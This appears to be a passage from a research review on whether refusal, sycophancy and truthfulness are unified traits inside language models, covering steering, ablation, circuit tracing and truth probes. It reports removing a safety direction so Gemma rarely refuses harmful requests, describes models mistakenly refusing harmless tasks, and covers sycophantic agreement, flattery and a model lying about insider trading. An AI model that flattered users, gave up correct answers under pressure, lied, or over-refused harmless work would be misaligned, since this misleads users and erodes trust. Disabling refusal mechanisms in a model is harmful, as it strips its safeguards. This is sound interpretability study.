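Removal experiments are better evidence that refusal has several components. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, the model rarely refused harmful requests. But it still refused between a third and a half of the requests it had previously refused that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. Those refusals must depend partly on something else. Most of Gemma's 11 separate directions also caused refusals when added but made almost no difference when removed. So adding a direction can cause refusals even if the model's own refusals don't depend on it.

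Over-refusals may have yet another structure. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a violent sentence. They calculated a separate direction for each task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single direction captured 80% of the set of directions for harmful requests but only 47% of the set for over-refusals. The gap was far smaller in the other models they tested (79% and 75% in Qwen 2.5 7B, 74% and 67% in Gemma 3 4B), so the difference may be mostly specific to Llama.

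Maskey and colleagues also separate the claim that changing a single direction changes a behaviour from the claim that a single direction summarises how the model represents it. People often conflate the two when they call a behaviour linear. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that the first can be true of refusal in general while the second is false.

### What strong steering can hide

The directions might have similar effects simply because a very strong push ends in refusal whatever mechanism it acts on. In that case, the similarity wouldn't show that they share a mechanism. The weak effect of random latents shows that not every push causes refusal, but there could still be several separate mechanisms that each produce it.

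High strengths also hide differences of degree. Suppose that the probability of refusing depends on the steering strength $\alpha$ and on how effective the direction is, $g$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha g}}$$

A direction with $g$ = 0.1 is twice as effective as one with $g$ = 0.05. At a strength of 10, the model refuses 73% of prompts with the first direction and 62% with the second. At a strength of 100, it refuses over 99% with either, so a researcher who tested only this strength would conclude that they are equally effective.

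Gemma's results follow this pattern. At a strength of 60, the direction for incomplete requests made the model refuse 47% of the harmless prompts, and the direction for help with crimes made it refuse all of them. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions have different effects at moderate strengths and become nearly identical only at high strengths. They maintain that the directions share the same trade-off, since refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together along every one.

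But the differences at moderate strength don't show that the mechanisms are separate. If a later stage responds only to the score $x \cdot w$, a direction at a wide angle to $w$ will need a stronger push than one close to it, so the curves will differ even though there is only one mechanism. Results from testing one direction at a time therefore fit either a single mechanism or separate ones.

Combining two moderate pushes could help distinguish a shared refusal stage from separate mechanisms. Suppose it takes 10 units to trigger a refusal, and a researcher adds 6 units along the crime direction and 6 along the direction for incomplete requests. If both directions feed one shared stage, the total is 12 and the model refuses. If each has its own mechanism with a threshold of 10, neither threshold is reached and the model answers. The directions would have to be close to perpendicular, or each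 push would also count towards the other threshold. Joad and colleagues steered along one direction at a time, so we can't tell from their data which prediction is right. Steering does not always make behaviours look alike, since it can change one form of sycophancy and leave others mostly unchanged.

### Following the effect through the model

Another way to test for a shared stage is to trace what happens inside the model after steering. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha did this for refusals of harmful requests in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026). They obtained three steering vectors for the same layer of each model, one by difference in means and two by different kinds of training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the steering effect, and kept the most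 important connections as a subnetwork, which they call a circuit.

To check a circuit, they steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. They scored the result as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the next word it would choose with steering over the one it would choose without it. $C$ stands for the circuit alone, $M$ for the whole steered model and $\varnothing$ for the unsteered model. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole effect. About a tenth of the connections were enough for a score of 0.85.

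The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector carried most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size scored below 0.1. Most of the effect passed through the information that attention brings in from earlier tokens, and very little through changes in which tokens the model attends to. When Cheng and colleagues prevented those changes, steering lost only about 9% of its effect.

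This is the best evidence so far that different directions can act on refusal through a shared route, and it doesn't depend on the final refusal rates alone. But all three vectors came from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so they may be different estimates of one kind of refusal. The circuits also show how steering spreads, which may not be how refusals normally arise. Repeating the tracing with one vector for crimes and another for incomplete requests would test Joad and colleagues' claim more directly.

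Khindkar and Povarova come closest to such a comparison and reach the opposite conclusion. In their tests, Gemma 2 9B refused every harmful request and every question about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Switching off latents associated with harm reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55%, but the model still refused every question about itself. Switching off latents associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

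They considered whether the model has two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed a shared refusal stage. They favoured separate circuits because the latents for questions about the model itself already had some effect at layer 9, while the harm latents had an effect only from layer 20. But two detectors at different depths could also produce this pattern while feeding a shared stage. At layer 31, switching off the harm latents also made the model less likely to refuse questions about itself, as one would expect near a shared stage. With 20 or fewer prompts of each kind and only three of 42 layers tested, the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

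Their other main result supports the distinction between whether a model refuses and how it refuses. They added the harm direction while the model answered questions about itself, at strengths low enough to keep its replies coherent. The model still refused in most cases, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. A random direction of the same size had no such effect. The reverse experiment, which used the other direction and harmful requests, changed the wording much less.

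On current evidence, refusal has no single direction, at least where researchers have compared several kinds of it, and its code is only partly uniform. A probe for refusals of hate speech should work fairly well on refusals to help with crimes, but one for refusals of incomplete requests would be nearly useless on the over-refusal set. There is a good case that refusals of harmful requests share a control point. A control point common to all refusals is plausible, but the shared latents and similar steering results don't establish it.

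### Whether refusal is a trait at all

Even a proven control point would not show that refusal is one trait. A locksmith may turn down a job because it looks like a burglary, because the lock needs tools they don't own, or because the caller's address makes no sense. Nobody would explain all three refusals by saying the locksmith has a refusing character. The first shows scruples, the second shows a realistic view of what they can do, and the third shows almost nothing about their character.

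Caution is a disposition to respond to one sort of condition, the risk of a serious mistake, with many sorts of behaviour, whereas refusal is one sort of behaviour that occurs under many sorts of conditions. Refusals are so alike, often down to the opening words, that it would not be surprising if they shared a final stage of processing. That shared stage could come from the similarity of the replies rather than from anything the reasons for refusing have in common.

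How alike the replies are also depends on how refusals are identified. Joad and colleagues used an automatic classifier, which agreed with human judges on 96% of the replies where the judges agreed with each other. In disputed cases, it could apply the label too broadly. For example, when someone asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked, the classifier recorded a refusal. If clarifying questions count as refusals, the term covers almost any reply that doesn't immediately do what the user asked.

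A tendency to avoid helping with harm is a better candidate for a trait. It covers many subjects, the safety directions resemble one another more than they resemble the other directions, and removing one safety direction affects most of the refusals that express this tendency. The tendency also differs from refusing. Khindkar and Povarova cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models separately encode the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it, at different tokens. A model that had lost its tendency to refuse might therefore still encode the request's harmfulness, and this could affect its response in another way, such as by leading it to add a warning.

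## Sycophancy, where one word covers separable behaviours

Unlike refusals, sycophantic replies can look very different from one another. A sycophantic model may accept a user's wrong sum, call an ordinary essay brilliant, or abandon a correct answer as soon as the user asks whether it is sure. People group these replies together because each gives users what they presumably want to hear. Vennemeyer and colleagues investigated whether agreement and praise also share an internal representation in a model.

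### Agreement, praise and a wrong sum

In their main example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model also answers 5, it shows *sycophantic agreement*. If the user had said 6 and the model had answered 6, that would be *genuine agreement*. With $c$ for the user's claim, $y$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the correct answer, the definitions are

$$\text{sycophantic agreement: } y = c \neq y^* \qquad\qquad \text{genuine agreement: } y = c = y^*$$

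*Sycophantic praise* is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user's claim is correct. A model that calls the user brilliant and then answers 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

A model that was bad at subtraction might also answer 5, without deferring to anyone. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore used only questions whose answers the model knew. To meet this standard, the model had to answer correctly at least 80% of the time when asked neutrally 50 times, and assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other.

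Praise has no correct answer to check against, and warm praise for this sum might be fair if the user is five years old. The researchers had users introduce themselves as mathematics professors at Caltech and counted all praise as sycophantic, so their praise direction may be a direction for praise in general. A follow-up paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), measured only the excess, by subtracting the praise that a contribution deserves given what one would expect of that user. By this measure, even this one form of sycophancy varies greatly between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised users in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its replies about chemistry.

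### How the directions separate

Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated directions from nine sets of examples, including arithmetic, geography and Spanish vocabulary, and compared the main direction for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement nearly coincide in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovers from layer 30 onward. The praise direction has a cosine below 0.2 with either agreement direction at every layer. The same pattern appeared in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

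The researchers had thought that a single overactive "agreement" feature might explain sycophantic agreement, and they take this geometry as evidence against it. But one agreement feature could produce the same geometry if the model also represents whether the answer is correct. Suppose that each activation has a component of size $a$ along an "agrees with the user" direction, positive for agreement and negative for disagreement. It also has a component of size $t$ along a perpendicular "answer is correct" direction, positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. If all four combinations are equally common, difference in means gives a multiple of $(a, -t)$ for sycophantic agreement and of $(a, t)$ for genuine agreement, so

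$$\cos = \frac{a^2 - t^2}{a^2 + t^2}$$

In early layers, before the model has worked out the sum, $t$ is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. Once $t$ and $a$ are equally large, the cosine is 0. If $t$ later shrinks relative to $a$, the directions partly realign. The pattern across layers is therefore compatible with a single tendency to agree. Praise is a clearer case of a separate behaviour, because no combination of agreement and correctness produces it.

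### Steering each behaviour

The refusal experiments showed that directions at right angles can still affect the same behaviour, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered three models. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the average of the largest change in either of the other behaviours.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
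|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

This is good evidence that praise is separable from agreement, but weaker evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separable from each other. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so increasing agreement in general could raise only sycophantic agreement, and decreasing it could lower only genuine agreement. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, so they would have seen much the same results if the models had a single representation of agreement.

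A harder test left more room for both rates to change. It used questions that invite misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, without checking that the model knew the answers. Before steering, Qwen3-30B began by agreeing with false claims in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised these rates by 2.9 and 0.1 points, and steering towards genuine agreement raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points. The effects are small, but a single control for both kinds of agreement can't explain them.

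Sycophantic and genuine agreement may be separately steerable even if a model has only one tendency to agree. Suppose the model has one agreement feature, $a$, and one correctness feature, $t$. Steering along $(a, -t)$ makes it more inclined to agree and less inclined to give the correct answer. Both changes favour agreement when the claim is false, but they oppose each other and may cancel out when it is true. Steering along $(a, t)$ instead favours agreement with true claims, while its effects on agreement with false claims may cancel out.

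The researchers also tested steering on SYCON-Bench, in which a user presses a false assumption over several turns. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, while steering it towards genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither kind of steering affected praise.

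Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only three behaviours, used only linear methods, and had no realistic benchmark for praise. To measure praise after steering, they had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and classified the adjective it chose. Steering could change that adjective without changing how the model responds to an actual essay.

### Two routes to giving in

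Sycophantic agreement may itself divide further. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible, the units that carry information between tokens. They gave Llama 3.1 8B science questions that it answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user stated a wrong opinion. They then reran the questions with the opinion included, replacing activations one layer or head at a time with those from the run without it, to see which replacements restored the correct answer.

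The opinion began to affect the final token around layer 12, before the model retrieved an answer at layer 17 and beyond. Disabling a small set of early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, more heads contributed to this agreement. When Chen and colleagues switched from multiple-choice to open questions, eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same.

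A user can also apply pressure without naming an answer, by asking "Are you sure?" This pressure acted through different attention heads, which suppressed the model's original answer in favour of a revised one. Disabling only the heads that carry a user's stated opinion might therefore leave the model just as likely to abandon a correct answer when questioned.

### Why one vector can still work

Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" with a single vector, such as a persona vector, which is a direction for a whole character trait. This seems to conflict with the finding that agreement and praise are separable. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain the apparent conflict using a theorem that Nora Belrose proved in a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI.

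Let $\delta$ be the difference in means between examples labelled sycophantic and the rest. Now take any linear score $\beta \cdot x + \alpha$ that predicts the labels better than a constant guess would. Belrose proved that, for the usual ways of measuring prediction error,

$$\beta \cdot \delta > 0$$

Adding $\delta$ to an activation therefore raises every such score, even if the labels combine several properties. Suppose agreement has the direction (1, 0), praise has the direction (0, 1), and the sycophantic examples contain more of both, so that $\delta$ = (3, 4). Steering 10 units along $\delta$ adds 6 units of agreement and 8 of praise. The vector increases both behaviours only because the examples contained both.

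If the sycophantic examples contained no extra praise, $\delta$ would be (3, 0) and steering would not change praise. The effect of steering therefore depends on how the examples are labelled. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses "sycophancy" to mean only that a model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one, so directions found from such examples may not affect flattery. The theorem is also about scores that can be read from the activations, and the model might not use those scores.

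### Building sycophancy from other traits

Another approach treats sycophancy as a compound of more basic traits. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), these come from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits and 24 narrower ones. One of the proposed recipes is

$$v_{\text{sycophancy}} \approx v_{\text{flexibility}} + v_{\text{sentimentality}} - v_{\text{inquisitiveness}}$$

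This recipe describes somebody who compromises easily, forms strong emotional bonds and asks few questions. Other recipes describe people who agree to avoid rejection or to gain an advantage. If several recipes were right, sycophancy could have different causes on different occasions, as caution does in the three-habit model.

The evidence so far is thin. Jain and colleagues compared a sycophancy direction with the six broad trait directions in small Llama and Qwen models and found it closest to extraversion. But lively examples and flattering examples may just share an enthusiastic style, which the difference-in-means method would pick up. They had not yet tested whether adding the trait directions together makes a model sycophantic.

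The components of sycophancy may also differ between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) measured the correlation between how agreeable a character was and how sycophantic a model's replies were when it played that character. The correlation was 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, close to zero in Qwen 3 0.6B, and −0.29 in Yi 6B Chat.

A more detailed study, *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, July 2026), had Gemma 2 9B play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations. From layer 14 onward, probes told these modes apart perfectly, while a language model that judged only the replies identified the right condition 57.8% of the time. However, each character had its own system prompt, and the probes might have detected the prompt. Without the character prompts, probes still reached 96.7%, but the situations then had to differ between modes,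 and Jain and colleagues accept that the probes may have picked up regularities in the text.

The modes share one dominant direction and use mostly the same attention heads, and this overlap may matter more. A single vector may work for these modes because they really do have something in common, not just because the labels grouped them together. But the overlap doesn't show that they have a common control point. Removing each mode's main directions changed the model's output by less than 7%, so the model seems to have other ways of producing the same behaviour.

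### A family of behaviours, or a trait with parts

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a family of distinct behaviours. So do Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, who reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. The tests disagree too. A benchmark that measures how models respond to factual challenges ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while one that measures emotional validation and similar behaviour ranked Gemini as the least. (Gemini is a family of models, so the two benchmarks may not have tested the same one.)

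On this view, "sycophantic" is like "jade" in Kim's argument. If a model's flattery does not help predict whether the model will give in on a factual question, people who want to predict or fix either behaviour do better to name that behaviour directly.

Someone who considers sycophancy a single trait can reply that traits normally have separable parts. A coach could teach an extravert to talk less in meetings without making them enjoy parties less, and this wouldn't show that extraversion was never a trait. Splitting by mechanism also has no obvious stopping point. If agreement and praise can't belong to one trait because they use different machinery, then giving in to a stated opinion and giving in to "Are you sure?" can't either, and closer study would probably split those again. So the argument against the broad trait would also rule out most of the narrow behaviours meant to replace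 it.

On this view, the parts would form a trait if they occurred together for a common reason. The obvious candidate is preference training, in which people compare a model's replies and training favours the ones they like. If people enjoy both agreement and praise, this training would strengthen both, whatever mechanisms produce them. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that such training is the primary cause of sycophancy. Testing that opinion would require an experiment that varies the training and measures both behaviours.

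A shared origin does not make two behaviours one trait. A summer of gardening can give someone both a tan and calluses, but people don't think of these as a single trait. Agreement and praise would have a better claim if both depended on what the user would be glad to hear. Researchers could test this by changing only how much the user seems to care, for example by having the user mention that they have spent a year on the theory they are describing. If the model then becomes both more agreeable and more flattering, the two behaviours are responding to the same thing, regardless of how their internal directions are related.

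### What it means for the parts to occur together

The Social Sycophancy Scale provides the kind of evidence psychologists use to show that a trait has parts. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery." The final scale's eight statements form three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A model with three correlated factors fitted the ratings significantly better than a model with one.

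There was also evidence of a general factor behind all eight statements. The usual measure, $\omega_h$, is the share of variation in total scores that a general factor accounts for. It was 0.70 in one sample and 0.61 in the next. Taken at face value, this is what we would expect from a trait with separable parts.

But it matters what varied. Each person rated one conversation, and the researchers had prompted some of the chatbots to agree and flatter and others to challenge the user. In the first of these samples, the sycophantic chatbots averaged 4.46 for uncritical agreement and the others 2.70. For obsequiousness, the averages were 3.82 and 2.17. If the groups were equally large, the overall standard deviations were about 1.20 and 1.22, and the difference between the groups would by itself produce a correlation of

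$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(4.46 - 2.70) \times \tfrac{1}{2}(3.82 - 2.17)}{1.20 \times 1.22} \approx 0.50$$

The actual correlation was 0.61, so most of it could come from the prompts. Within each group, the correlation would be only about 0.2. Even this might partly reflect how the raters score, since someone who finds a chatbot irritating may mark it down on everything.

The scale therefore supports a claim about how people perceive responses. It doesn't show that models which flatter more also agree more, and neither does *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In that study, prompting chatbots to be more sycophantic increased both flattery and agreement in all 30 tasks. So one instruction can change both behaviours, but possibly only because the models have learned what people mean by "sycophantic".

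Syco-bench compares many models on four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user in an argument, adopts the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Across models, the scores are generally only weakly related. Syco-bench suggests that the tests may capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some of them may not measure it well.

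Weak correlations between sycophantic behaviours don't rule out a shared origin. As Ye and colleagues point out, developers now train models to resist factual pushback, and a model trained that way may remain highly sycophantic in social and emotional conversations. This training would then have weakened only one of two behaviours that preference training had strengthened together. But that would make "sycophantic" less useful for predicting what current models do.

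At present, "sycophantic" is best understood as a summary of several measured behaviours, much as socioeconomic status summarises income and education. The claim that a model tends to give in to stated opinions is safer, because that tendency carries over from multiple-choice to open questions and from one turn to the next. In the models that Chen and colleagues studied, largely the same attention heads carry the opinion each time.

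## Truthfulness, and whether one code for truth serves every subject

Vennemeyer and colleagues called an answer sycophantic only after establishing, by asking neutrally, that the model could give the right one. Other researchers have tried to read what a model treats as true from its activations. This would be easiest if the model represented truth in the same way for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make this uniformity one of their conditions for calling a representation belief-like. Fodor required an internal representation for each belief, but Herrmann and Levinstein also require that a single method can read them all.

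### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a representation inside a model that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They explain their standards for it with an imaginary model whose activations have only two entries, so each sentence is a point on a plane and an arrow shows the supposed direction of truth. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

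*Accuracy* requires true sentences to lie further along the arrow than false ones, at least on questions the model should get right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models perform so well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, which have much in common besides being true. For example, most are easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them.

*Coherence* requires sentences with the same meaning to fall at about the same point along the arrow. "Paris is in France, and Toronto is in Canada" should keep its position when its halves are swapped, while "A is to the left of B" should be far from its negation. Coherence need not be perfect, since people are not perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely satisfy a formal theory of coherence exactly, and treats coherence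 as a matter of degree.

*Uniformity* requires the same direction in the model's internal representations to separate true from false sentences about both cities and plants. If the direction were reversed for plants, it would not meet this requirement, because anyone using it to identify true sentences would need a different rule for each subject.

The *use* criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then asking the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

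Harding (2023) had already proposed criteria for when a probe has found a representation of a grammatical property, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein say that Harding's information criterion corresponds to their accuracy criterion. They consider the misrepresentation criterion redundant, because anything that tags sentences as true can tag a false one by mistake. Testing for use is harder with belief than with grammar. A model that represents "people" as singular should write "is" after it, but the effect of a false belief depends on what the model is trying to do. None of Harding's criteria corresponds to uniformity, which suggests that representation in general does not require it.

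### Why uniformity is a practical demand

Researchers can train a truth probe only on questions they know the answers to, but they would like to use it on other questions too, for instance to check whether a model that recommends a job candidate believes the reasons it gives. A probe trained on statements about the locations of cities can do this only if the model represents truth about candidates in the same way as truth about cities.

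Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They grant that a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way, and that it would then have beliefs in "some sense", though no single belief-like representation. They object that nobody would know where to look for such a model's beliefs about a new subject. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation at all. Schwitzgebel, for example, identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions, so his account would not require uniformity.

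The demand for uniformity depends on what people can measure, so better methods can satisfy it in new ways. Truth becomes readable at later layers when sentences are more complex, presumably because the model has to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B". A rule that predicted which layer to read for each sentence would count as uniform, even if no single direction at a single layer worked for every sentence.

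One argument for looking inside models was that they offered little behaviour to interpret, since they only produced text and nobody could pay them for accurate forecasts. That argument is weaker now that Smolin and Wilder have predicted the decisions of capable models from a single degree of belief inferred from the models' answers. The argument from lying is stronger, because a liar's answers can't be taken at face value.

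### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Early truth probes did well on simple factual sentences but poorly when sentences were negated. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on the activations for true and false sentences about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested them on subjects they had left out. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for the 30B version of LLaMA. On scientific facts the probes were right 81 to 83% of the time. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the test sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60%.

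Guessing would give 50%, so a probe that scores 37% is detecting something that tends to go with falsehood in sentences containing "not". It might detect, for instance, that "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are related, which holds for both the original sentence and its negation.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that in LLaMA 13B the direction from false to true statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite. They listed three possible explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features that happen to correlate with truth, such as the size of numbers. It might represent the truth of each type of statement separately, "without having a unified truth feature". Or it might have one truth direction mixed with other features whose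 correlation with truth varies between sets of statements.

Herrmann and Levinstein cite the hypothesis of separate features as weak evidence against uniformity, but Marks and Tegmark favoured the mixture hypothesis. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites were generally more accurate on other subjects. Adding a direction found this way to LLaMA 2 13B's activations shifted its answers on false Spanish translations towards "true" by 85% of the full possible effect, and subtracting it shifted its answers on true ones towards "false" by 97%. However, a direction that separated likely from unlikely text, regardless of truth, achieved 70% and 54%, so part of the effect may come from how probable a sentence sounds.

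In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler turned the mixture into an equation. Each statement's activation is

$$x = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for that set of statements, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ tracks truth, and $t_P$ tracks truth with the sign reversed for negated statements. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on the scores of a probe trained only on plain statements, first where $t_P$ is longer ($t_G$ = (1, 0), $t_P$ = (0, 2)) and then where $t_G$ is longer ($t_G$ = (2, 0), $t_P$ = (0, 1)).

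| Statement | Activation, reversing part longer | Score | Activation, general part longer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

When the reversing part is longer, the probe mislabels every negated statement. Yet the first entry alone sorts all four statements correctly in both cases, and difference in means finds that entry once the training set includes negations. If the parts are equally long, the directions for plain and negated statements are at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark found for cities. So even when the model has a general truth direction, a probe can fail to transfer because its training examples did not isolate that direction.

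Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler trained a classifier on both plain and negated statements, and it labeled simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether similar wording could explain why probes trained on one subject work on another. A classifier trained only on the words of plain and negated statements about cities did no better than chance on negated statements about translations. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96% and 99% on those statements.

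### Layers, sums and lists of cities

The balance between the two parts changes across the model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

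In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it worked well by the middle layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and his co-authors had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The old negation failure therefore looks like a stage in the model's processing.

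Poulis and colleagues also varied the task. Truth became readable at later layers for sums than for facts, which makes sense if the model has to work out 37 + 15 before it can judge the answer. Even so, a probe trained on one-step sums at layer 25 separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Statements about sums and cities have little in common besides being true or false, so this is strong evidence for a partly shared code.

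Probes generalized poorly to harder tasks. One set of statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, and another set listed five cities. A probe trained on the lists of two scored only 0.57 on the lists of five, while a probe trained on the lists of five scored 0.82. Truth was still partly readable for the longer lists, but not in the form that worked for the shorter ones. Performance had already dropped at three cities, perhaps because a model can check a list of two without counting.

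Other failures are harder to interpret. Probes trained on sums with three operations did poorly even on those sums, but a small model may not have computed whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 by the end of the equation. In that case it has no belief for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so they can't tell whether the probes failed because of the models' arithmetic or because of how the models represent truth.

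Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities and "Answer:" after it also changed the truth direction, which was then almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. Adding the question also helped some probes transfer between subjects. For example, a probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to facts about cities without the question but reached 0.96 with it.

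### A spectrum from general to specific

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) varies the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. Its statements cover definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. It also includes tests of lying. In one, Llama 3.3 70B abandoned its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to have a doctorate.

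Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but they did little better than chance on sycophantic lying (AUROC around 0.55). A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues concluded that general and domain-specific truth directions both exist, and that a probe trained on one domain often picks up a mixture of them.

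To pull these apart, they trained a probe on all the domains and ablated its direction from every activation. They then trained another probe on what was left, ablated its direction as well, and so on. This produced a series of directions at right angles to one another. The first had accuracies from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading, and the next four also did well across the domains. Next they removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. Finally they trained probes on one domain at a time, and most of the resulting directions worked well on their own domain and close to chance on the others. (The main text and the appendix disagree about how many directions they removed along the way, so the exact counts deserve little weight.)

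Another experiment erased everything that let a linear probe recognise one kind of truth. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind of statement, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. So some directions also seem to be shared by several domains but not all.

A direction that separates true from false statements in every subject tested may still not be a shared code. A model could mark truth in geography along (1, 0, 0), in chemistry along (0, 1, 0) and in law along (0, 0, 1). These are three unrelated codes, yet the direction (1, 1, 1) would score every true statement 1 and every false one −1. Only a new subject would reveal the difference. If the model marked truth in medicine along a fourth axis, the combined probe would score every medical statement 0. Finding five general directions doesn't rule out separate codes either, since each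 domain could contribute several directions of its own. Ying and colleagues trained their probe for all domains on examples from every domain they tested it on, so its success with sycophancy doesn't show that sycophantic answers share a code with ordinary facts. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of sharing.

In one of the domains, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, and the researchers count *true* statements as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on this set, so the direction that works both here and on ordinary facts must be tracking something besides truth.

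Steering gave little support to the general direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. Adding domain-specific directions improved the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction worsened them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the general direction had also absorbed variation due to sycophancy, which doesn't help with factual questions. Still, the general direction has not so far met the standard of use. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a sum of domain-specific directions, and that only those directions affect the output.

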